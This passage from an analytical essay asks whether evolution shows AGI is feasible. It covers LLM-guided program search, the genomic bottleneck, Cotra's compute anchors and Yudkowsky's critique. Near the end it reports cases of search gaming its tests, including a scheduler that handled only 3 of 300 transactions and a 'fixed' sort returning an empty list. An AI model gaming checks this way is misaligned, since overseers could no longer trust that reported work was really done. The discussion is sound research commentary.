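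Plotnitsky had raised the same doubt about simulating a brain, and Chalmers responded by listing what had to be done and guessing how long it would take. He allowed until the end of this century for cells and their connections, another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He had no comparable list for evolution, though he noted that artificial evolution already had some strong accomplishments after a few decades.

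Premise (3″) concerns only computing speed. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires someone to know which features of the natural world the simulation needs, or to find them by trial and error. The trials could take a great deal of computing, because a simulated world that will eventually stop producing anything new may look just as promising at first as one that won't.

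## Evolutionary search guided by language models

Tierra and Avida got their new programs from random mutations. Since 2023, several research groups have used a large language model to write them instead. The model modifies an existing program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best programs go into the model's prompts for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection", with the model supplying the variation and the test serving as the fitness function. Of the methods now in use, this one comes closest to combining evolutionary search with human engineering.

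### One cycle on the cap set problem

*FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) announced a Google DeepMind system that used this method on open mathematical problems, including the cap set problem. Here, a point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of points in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, so 000, 011 and 022 can't all belong to one. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. Checking every possibility is infeasible because, according to *X-evolve* (2025), there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 points when n is 8.

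FunSearch looks for a short program that gives each point a priority. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains that a fixed routine then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the size of the finished set. People write the routine and the test, and the model writes only the priority function.

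With three digits there are 27 points, and the largest cap set has nine. A cycle might go like this:

1. The starting program gives every point the same priority, so the routine takes them in numerical order. It keeps the eight points that contain no 2 and has to reject all the others. The score is 8.
2. The system puts this program into a prompt and asks the model for better versions. (Once it has several programs, FunSearch shows the model two at a time, so that the model can combine them.)
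3. One new version prefers points without a 2. It picks the same eight points and scores 8. Another squares the first two digits, adds the squares, divides by 3, and prefers points whose last digit equals the remainder, such as 112. There are nine of these points and no three of them form a forbidden triple, so it scores 9.
4. The system stores the new programs with their scores and builds the next prompt mostly from the better ones.

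Partial solutions also earn partial scores in larger versions of the problem. With eight digits, the starting program scores 256. A program that applied the rule about squares to two groups of three digits, and avoided 2s in the remaining two digits, would score at least 9 × 9 × 4 = 324. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts that the best set known before FunSearch had 496 points, and that FunSearch found one with 512.

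### FunSearch and three systems from 2025

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch from single functions to whole files of code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop to improve a coding agent, a program that lets a language model use tools to write software. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) was designed to reduce the number of programs a search has to test.

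| System | Task | Programs tested | Starting point or earlier record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Largest cap set with eight digits | Typically millions | 496 points | 512 points |
| AlphaEvolve | Multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices | Typically thousands | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fix problems in existing software (SWE-bench) | 80 | 20% solved | 50% solved |
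| ShinkaEvolve | Fit 26 circles into a square, with the largest total radius | 150 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper on FunSearch, reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached the system's record of 512 points. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers also contributed by studying the winning programs, noticing symmetries in the solutions, and restricting the search to solutions with those symmetries. This much smaller search led to the largest improvement in 20 years to a related bound on how fast cap sets grow with n.

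AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary way takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, where the saving matters. The University of Lille has since catalogued a variant that needs no complex numbers.

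AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than the method itself. It started with a standard program that searches by gradient descent and improved it through 15 successive changes. Novikov and colleagues also tested the system on more than 50 other mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and it cut the training time of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 1 per cent.

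The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead. Their first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an agent from an archive. That agent read the records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The agents acquired more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

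The improvements also helped with a language model and coding tasks that the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The evolved agent also solved 28.9 per cent of a different set of coding tasks, twice as many as the original. The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout the run because retraining it would have been too expensive.

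ShinkaEvolve's improvement was only about 0.005 per cent, and the result is interesting because of the number of programs it needed. That number depends partly on the prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that left out most of the advice.

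### Removing selection, the archive or the model

The developers of these systems also tested them with parts removed. FunSearch's developers used a task related to cap sets in which a complete solution has 3,003 elements. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs. When they removed the evolution, so that the model saw only the original prompt each time, no run succeeded. A version with a single population instead of several separate ones came closer but also found no complete solution. Comparing the full system with one reduced version involves ten runs, five of each. If the method made no difference and two of the ten succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the removed part helps. The full system also found larger sets on average, which is better evidence.

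Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution on two tasks: matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. It did worse on both. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse when it used only a small language model.

The archive was important in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. Similarly, the eventual winners among Lenski's bacteria were at first less fit than their rivals. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to use this hidden potential. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that it guides the search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. When Zhang and colleagues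 had the original agent make all the changes, so that improvements in coding could not lead to better changes, the gains soon tapered off.

FunSearch's developers also replaced the language model with random mutations, which inserted, deleted and altered operations in the programs. They adjusted the mutations by hand until these could reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found. The search still stalled, and after more than 50 million programs no run had come within 240 elements of a complete solution. With the model, about two million programs were enough to reach one. Random mutation still did better than the developers expected, which they credited to the fixed routine and the selection process.

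It is less clear how strong the model has to be. With StarCoder, an open model that did slightly worse than its usual one, FunSearch found no complete solution but still beat the previous bound on cap sets. *LEVI* (2026) argues that better search design can substitute for a larger model, and reports needing as little as one-fifteenth of the samples that other methods need with the same model and budget.

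A conventional genetic algorithm sometimes beats a language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared the two at finding codes that protect quantum computers from errors. On a measure of how much information the codes can hold, the genetic algorithm scored 47 per cent higher with 14,000 tests than the model did with 213,000. But on the lattices where the model had failed, the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most a third as high as the model's best code on a measure that includes error protection, about which the genetic algorithm received no feedback. The model also found a new type of code that small random edits to a program could not have produced.

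### Repeated sampling at equal cost

A fairer test of selection compares it with spending the same money on asking the model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeping the best answer. Gideoni and colleagues did this for nine mathematical problems, with $20 per method per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

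The way people formulated the problem mattered much more than the search. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and every method tested improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

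*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated sampling with three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Two of the systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, are successors from 2026 that adapt their search strategy as they run. Comparisons usually let each method generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as a program written from scratch.

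With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think a good program for this task can be improved through many successive edits. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped, so a larger token budget might favour evolution more.

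As in the toy problem with eight-bit strings, selection works only when there is a series of improvements leading to the solution. If the model can write a nearly optimal program on its first try, selection can improve it very little.

Even where selection helps, the elaborate archives may be unnecessary. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that repeatedly prompting a model to edit the best verified solution so far gave better results than both repeated sampling and evolution. It also found that the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on the three kinds of problem it tested. However, Oved and colleagues note that it measures compute by elapsed time, not tokens. Its result also conflicts with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where the archive helped. The two studies used different tasks, and nobody has shown which is more typical.

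### Search that is not blind

A language model's changes are much more likely to be useful than random mutations, because the model has learned from programs that people wrote. These systems are therefore poor evidence for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. FunSearch's test with random mutations is more relevant, and the search stalled in that test.

Counting only the programs tested also leaves out most of the resources the search depends on. FunSearch's developers estimate that a search of two million programs using the language model StarCoder takes 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, about 0.5 per cent of the energy used to train the model. StarCoder also learned from code that programmers had written. A comparison of the search with natural selection should count at least some of the training and the programmers' work.

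The model did not simply repeat a known answer, though, because no one had previously found a cap set with 512 points. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) adds that FunSearch's usual model was apparently not trained on data specifically about cap sets, or even about mathematics in general. A search that starts from human knowledge can go beyond it, at least where a program can check the results. The training data of later models may include the record-breaking program, so new tests on the same problem are less informative.

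Defenders of the evolutionary argument can reply that it always allowed engineers to use their intelligence, as Chalmers's version does, and that this includes using a model trained on human work. The reply is correct, so the objection about blindness counts only against the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

But the reply also makes the history of life less relevant, because the more a search depends on human knowledge, the more its success depends on whether that knowledge is sufficient. Human knowledge was sufficient for cap sets and circle packings. Premise (3′) assumes that people, or models that have learned from them, also know enough to make useful proposals for AGI.

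Good proposals could greatly reduce the compute a search needs. Suppose a search for AGI needed only 80 candidates, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, and each required a training run as large as Grok 4's. The total would be 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 2.5 trillion times less than Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution. At $300 million a run, the search would cost $24 billion, which large technology companies could afford. Nobody knows whether 80 candidates would be anywhere near enough, but the example shows why a defender would prefer guided search to rerunning evolution.

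### The need for an automatic test

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic test. A program can count the points in a cap set in a fraction of a second, but many of the tasks AGI would have to perform take months to show results or need a person to judge them. Researchers also have not agreed on a test for AGI itself.

Even for mathematical problems, designing the test can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A careless test can reward the wrong thing. In one task that Oved and colleagues studied, a program had to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three, yet it scored five times as high as the best program from repeated sampling. Once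 the researchers required all 300, evolution's advantage over repeated sampling fell to 2 per cent.

A test of general intelligence would be much harder to protect against such shortcuts, because no one can list everything a generally intelligent system should do. Zhang and colleagues used coding ability as a substitute. This makes sense for an agent that must rewrite its own code, but an agent could become an excellent programmer and remain poor at, say, negotiation or scientific judgement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a 2026 successor, Hyperagents, which can also change the procedure it uses to modify itself. That removes one fixed part of the design, but a better procedure still needs some measure of success.

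Other researchers have tried to do without an external test. According to *FrugalEvo* (2026), a system called Squeeze Evolve selects candidates by how confident the models are in their own answers. This extends the method to questions that no program can check, but it could also favour answers that are confident and wrong.

People could also judge the candidates. They couldn't review FunSearch's millions of programs, but a panel of experts could spend a week with each of 80 or 150 candidates. The panel might well recognise AGI if they saw it, but it would be harder to decide which candidates to build on earlier, when all of them were still far from general intelligence. A panel that kept only the most impressive candidates would have rejected two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

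## Whether engineers need to repeat evolution at all

Search guided by language models keeps evolution's cycle of variation and selection but makes each round more productive. Engineers might also do without the cycle. This is consistent with premise (3′), under which, if evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers can build it without extreme difficulty, by whatever method they choose.

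In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that engineers would probably use a different method from evolution. Natural selection changed genomes over many generations, and each brain then learned during its owner's life. Byrnes thinks people can write the learning algorithm themselves, without repeating the long search that produced it.

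### Writing the learning algorithm directly

When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network and the network plays the game. People often compare the learning algorithm to natural selection and the trained network to a brain. Byrnes prefers a different comparison:

| In people | In the Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the program |
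| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained program plays |

Evolution doesn't appear in the right-hand column, because engineers did its job when they wrote the code.

Byrnes doubts one scenario, in which an automated search produces AGI, does most of the design work so that nobody understands how the result learns, and is no longer needed once the AGI is running. He doesn't object to automated search in general, and he could imagine AGI with any two of these three features. For example, a search might tune a few settings in an algorithm that people had designed, or the learning process might continue while the system is in use, as it does in a brain.

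His main reason is that automated search and human design suit different problems. Search works best for things that are very complicated but take little computation to run. An image classifier has to capture the shapes and colours of countless objects, which nobody could write down by hand, but a computer can run one thousands of times a second. By contrast, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. These rely on a few general principles, such as that something seen before is likely to be seen again, but running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

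Slow tests also limit how much a search can discover. If each candidate needs a month of learning before anyone can tell whether it is better than the last, ten years of testing one at a time would supply at most 120 bits of information. Testing a thousand at once and keeping the best would supply about ten bits a month, or 1,200 in all. That is plenty for tuning settings, but very little for designing a complicated algorithm from nothing. Byrnes expects programmers faced with such slow tests to study what went wrong and form hypotheses, which is ordinary engineering.

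Critics pointed out that researchers had already used evolutionary search to find new rules for reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that in one such experiment, the part the search discovered contained at most 104 bits, and that using it would probably take thousands of lines of human-written code.

He also expects an algorithm discovered by search to run more slowly, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so a network has to build a sorting procedure out of multiplications, while a programmer would use the chip's fast instructions for comparing numbers. One commenter thought the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten if engineers chose a network that suited the hardware, but neither of them had measured it.

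Byrnes considered his argument weakest against a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can keep learning without further training. He thought such a system would be hard to produce, because a network that already knows what a textbook says has little to gain from learning to read it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already a partial example. Gradient descent had given it knowledge and some ability to work things out from the text it was given, which no one had coded. Later models have far more of this ability, which weakens the prediction that people will understand how an AGI learns. It weakens the claim about how much computation is needed much less, because gradient descent produced these abilities without putting generations of networks through separate lifetimes.

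### How little the genome can specify

Byrnes supports his comparison between genomes and code by noting that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit on how much of the brain's wiring the genome can specify the "genomic bottleneck".

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or about one bit for every 17,000 synapses in the brain. Identifying one neuron among ten billion takes about 33 bits, so a complete list of connections would need roughly 500,000 times the genome's capacity. So the genome must contain rules for growing a brain that can learn, and nearly everything an adult knows has to come from experience.

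Byrnes qualified the comparison after a reader objected that the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information they store. A perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion synapses would store nothing. He still thinks that people learn almost all their knowledge, even on very conservative assumptions. But the genome's rules still matter, because animals are born with impressive instincts, and the rules for those also have to fit in the genome's limited space.

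The bottleneck means that engineers could design something much smaller than a finished brain. Some of the 750 megabytes is for the liver and the skeleton, and some of the rest is for functions an AGI doesn't need, such as regulating a heartbeat or recoiling from large spiders. Byrnes expects engineers to borrow principles from the neocortex's learning algorithm, ignore most of the rest of the brain, and develop their own reward signals by trial and error.

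### Why a short genome could still be expensive

A short description can still be very hard to find. A string of 300 bits fits in 38 bytes, but finding it by guessing could take 10^90 attempts. On Cotra's estimate, evolution used around 2 × 10^31 operations for every bit the genome can hold. If human intelligence depends on a few million bits that have to be just right, and engineers can find them only by testing whole brains, the genome's small size would do little to make the search easier.

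Cotra's forecast includes an estimate for a similar case. In her "genome anchor", she assumes that transformative AI needs as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, and that each test of a change takes years of experience. Epoch AI reports a median estimate of about 10^33 FLOP. This is 100 million times less than her estimate for evolution, because she assumes engineers can search with gradients. It is still two million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

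Byrnes would reply that engineers don't have to search for the bits, because learning algorithms are simple enough to invent. In 2021, he thought AGI didn't exist yet because nobody had invented the right algorithm, just as GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had invented the transformer, the network design it uses. The comparison explains why even an algorithm that needs only a page of code can take a long time to appear, but it gives no way to tell whether the next one is five years away or a hundred.

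Byrnes argues that evolution could have taken so long to produce a technological civilisation even if the algorithm is simple, because a capable learning algorithm also needs suitable rewards, enough neurons and the right surroundings, including a culture full of ideas. Early humans gained little from sharing ideas without listeners or from listening when no one was sharing. Engineers can give their system a library from the start. Some of evolution's delay may therefore be unrelated to the difficulty of the algorithm, though Byrnes doesn't estimate how much.

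His argument gives (3′) some of the support that Shulman and Bostrom said had to come from outside the history of life. It relies on what human engineers have invented, and would be just as strong if nobody knew how brains originated. But it also makes evolution less relevant in general. If engineers work so differently from evolution that the enormous resources it used are a poor guide to what they will need, then its success is also weak evidence that they will succeed.

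### The evolutionary estimate in dated forecasts

Forecasters have nonetheless used estimates of how much computation evolution took. Cotra's 2020 report combined six guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with that year's methods. Three assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain, but they differ in how much experience they assume it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

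| Guide | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes of experience per test | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome-sized set of parameters | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

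The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. Cotra then projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how fast algorithms would improve. She arrived at an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

The evolution estimate had little influence on that date because its weight was small and its total was so large that it mainly affected the chance of a very late arrival. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn wanted to reduce the weight to 3 per cent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the forecast barely changes if it uses only the estimate for a brain-sized network that needs hours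 to days of experience per test.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imagined debate in which he wrote both sides. He recalls that around 2006 someone on the internet estimated that human evolution had taken about 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurd as a forecast because it was the computation required by a method whose main attraction was that it needed no idea of how to design a mind. He argued that anyone with some idea would find a method that required less computation.

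Yudkowsky mainly objects to the comparison itself. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. When AGI arrives depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge, but people have a graph only for the first of these.

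This is a good objection to treating evolution's total as a prediction, but a weaker one to treating it as an upper bound. Rerunning evolution, unlike supplying 20 watts, is a method for building something. It is wasteful, but it would work if evolution didn't need much luck and simulating the environment didn't take too much computation.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents suggest a soft upper bound, though for Cotra's brain-sized networks. He answers that they are assuming the method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a human brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He concludes that, even on its own terms, the estimate "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times".

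The evolutionary bound is loose. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude above the largest known training run, and AGI could arrive anywhere in between. Training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in 20 years at their recent rate of growth, but in about 120 if they grew only as fast as Cotra expected computation to get cheaper. The bound is therefore compatible with AGI arriving next year or in the middle of the next century.

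Karnofsky agrees with much of this. He thinks people will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way Cotra's model describes, and that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. He uses the model to decide which dates would surprise him. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent or more by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

He uses evolution only in his reasoning about 2100. By then, he says, Cotra's model projects that people could afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. Her assumptions about prices and spending alone would leave them tens of thousands of times short, so the projection presumably also counts better algorithms. Cotra assumed that these would double the efficiency of training every two or three years, so 16 doublings, or about 40 years, would make up the difference. But then people could afford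 only a much cheaper search that they expected to do as well as evolution, which is a less secure basis for a bound than repeating evolution's computation.

Cotra argued that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, someone may well have found a cheaper one, which would make her own dates too late. She also thought other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, could make the dates too early, and she settled on 2050 as a rough central estimate.

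The evolutionary bound is therefore useful mainly against the claim that AGI must be many centuries away. Yudkowsky was right that it can't help anyone choose between forecasts of 2030 and 2060.

### What has happened since 2020

Six years later, Cotra's date looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but in leading AI systems their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Companies also spent longer on each training run. As a result, effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, or 140,000 over five years instead of 600. With the newer figures, a later model based on Cotra's gives a date of 2030.

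Researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that, between the two most recent large surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He had said separately that Cotra's dates were too late, and they were. But he expected a change of method to be the reason, and the retrospective finds no change as large as he expected. Language models also kept improving as developers trained them with more computation, rather than leveling off just above GPT-3.

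The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. GPT-4, released in 2023, managed tasks of a few minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

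Developers achieved this with very little computation compared with evolution. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year from 2020, Grok 4's training run in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with the methods Cotra assumed. This is ten times her median estimate for a single human lifetime, a thousandth of her lowest estimate for a brain-sized network, and about a trillionth of her estimate for evolution.

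Some commentators already call the newest systems AGI, and others reject the label. The retrospective treats AGI as something nobody has invented yet. The dispute is partly about definitions. Sarma and colleagues require a system to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, while another definition requires it to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Completing half of a set of well-defined software tasks is not enough to meet either definition. Other tests also have problems, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and their questions sometimes appear in training data.

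Better definitions would not end the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

Even someone who thinks AGI is far away can accept that much of what people do with their minds could be reproduced with far less computation than evolution used.

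### An easier problem, or an inheritance

One explanation is that general intelligence was never as difficult to produce as the amount of computation evolution used would suggest. Evolution used most of that computation on worms and insects, selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and had no gradients. A method that needed less computation was always possible, and engineers found one.

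The simplicity of that method supports this explanation. Byrnes was struck by how much GPT-3 had learned about the world from a simple algorithm with the "ridiculously simple" goal of predicting the next piece of text. If useful general abilities required millions of carefully chosen bits in the design, this algorithm should have failed no matter how much text it was trained on.

The other explanation is that language models inherited much of their ability from people. People with evolved brains wrote the training text, which records facts, methods, arguments and corrected mistakes that took thousands of years to accumulate. Copying these takes much less work than discovering them, just as a student can learn calculus in a year although mathematicians took centuries to develop it.

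At Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations per second, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 32. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had each reached that age, the computation behind this inheritance would total 10^35 operations. This is 200 million times what it took to train Grok 4, not counting the evolution that produced human brains. Nobody can say how much of this total a language model benefits from, because most of those people left no writing and most of what their brains did had nothing to do with general knowledge. But a model's training compute clearly leaves out much of the computation that contributed to its abilities.

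Language models also learn less efficiently than people. Someone who read four words a second for 16 hours a day would read about 1.7 billion words in 20 years, while developers train leading models on trillions. Children learn to speak and reason from far less. Evolution seems to have produced a better learning algorithm, or better built-in biases, than engineers have so far, and engineers make up for this with extra data. The parts of the genome behind this advantage could be the ones that took a lot of search to find.

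The best way to separate the two explanations would be to train a system without anything people had written or recorded. Some Go programs have learned this way through self-play, but only in one narrow field. DeepMind's AdA learned many tasks in a simulated world, but only tasks its designers had made possible there. No system trained this way has come close to a language model's range of abilities. This suggests that inheritance accounts for much of that range, although developers have put far less effort and computation into training without human data.

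Which explanation is right matters for the evolutionary argument, but not for an engineer who wants to build AGI, since the text is available either way. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would still write books, and a neural network could still learn from those books. The success of language models is therefore no evidence for premise (2′), that intelligence was not hard for evolution. It is also weak evidence for (3′), because evolution had no text to learn from, and engineers who do are solving a different and probably easier problem.

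A system that learns from human text isn't necessarily limited to what people already know, as FunSearch's record cap set shows. But an AGI would also need abilities that people rarely write down and that no program can check, such as judging which of two research projects to spend the next five years on. Neither human text nor the history of life shows how much more computation or invention engineers will need to produce those abilities.

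## Whether general intelligence could be created inadvertently

Nobody designed a translator or a calculator into GPT-3, yet training it to predict text gave it some ability at both. Some people who cite the evolutionary argument go further and infer that AGI itself could come about inadvertently. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence without understanding it or aiming at it.
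2. Producing general intelligence therefore requires neither understanding nor an aim.
3. People might therefore produce it without either.

The second step follows from the first, but the third needs another premise. Wind and water carve stone arches without understanding or aim, so arches require neither, but someone digging at random in a quarry probably won't produce one. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding, through an enormous amount of selection. People who don't understand intelligence would also need something to make up for that.

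"Inadvertently" can also mean four different things:

- Without understanding: people set out to build AGI and succeed, but can't explain how it works.
- Without intent: they were trying to build something else.
- Without notice: they have built it and don't realise.
- With no maker: it arises among programs that nobody is directing.

Evolution's example supports the first claim most directly. People who don't understand how to build AGI can deliberately search for it instead, and someone who wants AGI has a reason to pay for a large search. Someone with a different goal will pay only for as much search as that goal needs. By Cotra's estimate, evolution took 10^41 operations to reach human intelligence without aiming at it. No one will run a search of anything like that size by accident. Evolution's example has little bearing on the third claim, because no one existed who could notice anything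 until people had evolved. A process with no maker would resemble natural evolution most closely, but it would probably be as wasteful.

### Building what nobody understands

In his commentary on Chalmers's original article, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander rejected even the first claim. According to Chalmers, Aleksander argued that people could design a system more intelligent than themselves only if they first understood themselves completely and had a finished theory of how the human mind works, which psychologists are far from having.

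Chalmers replied that builders could get around the requirement to understand themselves first in at least two ways. They could simulate a brain in physical detail with little theory of how it works, and develop the theory later by experimenting on the simulation. They could also use artificial evolution or machine learning, which could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

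Evolution is a simpler counterexample, at least up to the human level, because it produced human intelligence before anyone existed to study psychology. It doesn't support Chalmers's argument above that level. But Go programs that learned through self-play became stronger than any human player, even though their programmers had no complete theory of Go to give them.

Aleksander's requirement is more plausible if "designing" means specifying every part. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that developers don't make current AI that way, and describe it as "grown" rather than crafted. Engineers choose the network's structure, the training data and the training procedure, and gradient descent then adjusts billions of numbers. The engineers can read all of these numbers and still not know why they produce a sensible answer to a question about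 tax law.

The description is fair, although "grown" may suggest that nobody could ever find out how such a system works. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a very small network had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It represented each number as a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations using trigonometric identities. The researchers discovered this method after training the network rather than designing it, much as Chalmers expected people to study a simulated brain after building it. But that network had a single layer and one simple task, and nobody has explained a leading language model in comparable detail.

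Developers already work "without understanding" if the phrase refers to the finished system. But they do understand much of what surrounds it, and someone who knew nothing about gradient descent, computer chips or testing would not get far. In the puzzle with 300 switches, a little understanding replaced more search than any computer could perform.

### Results nobody planned

Artificial evolution has often produced things that its operators did not intend. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. An evolutionary algorithm controlled the switches connecting a set of transistors, and the fitness function rewarded an oscillating output. One successful circuit was actually a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating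 its own.

The experimenters had not given the circuit a sensor or considered that it might use radio waves. It could use them because it was a physical object. A simulation of the board would have contained no radio waves unless a programmer had included them, the limitation Roli and colleagues emphasised.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects similar cases. In one, the computer artist Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high average speed over the short time he measured. In another, researchers evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program. One repaired version always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

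In each of these cases, the unplanned solution was easier to reach than the planned one, as falling over is easier than walking. A search for something else would therefore produce general intelligence only if that were the easiest way to a high score. For nearly any single task, a specialised program is easier, so these cases are weak evidence that a search could produce general intelligence by accident, though people sometimes cite them for that.

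Predicting text is an unusually broad task. The text includes chess games, legal disputes, recipes and proofs, and a network can't memorise enough phrases to predict all of it well. A few general skills may take up less of the network's capacity than a separate method for each subject.

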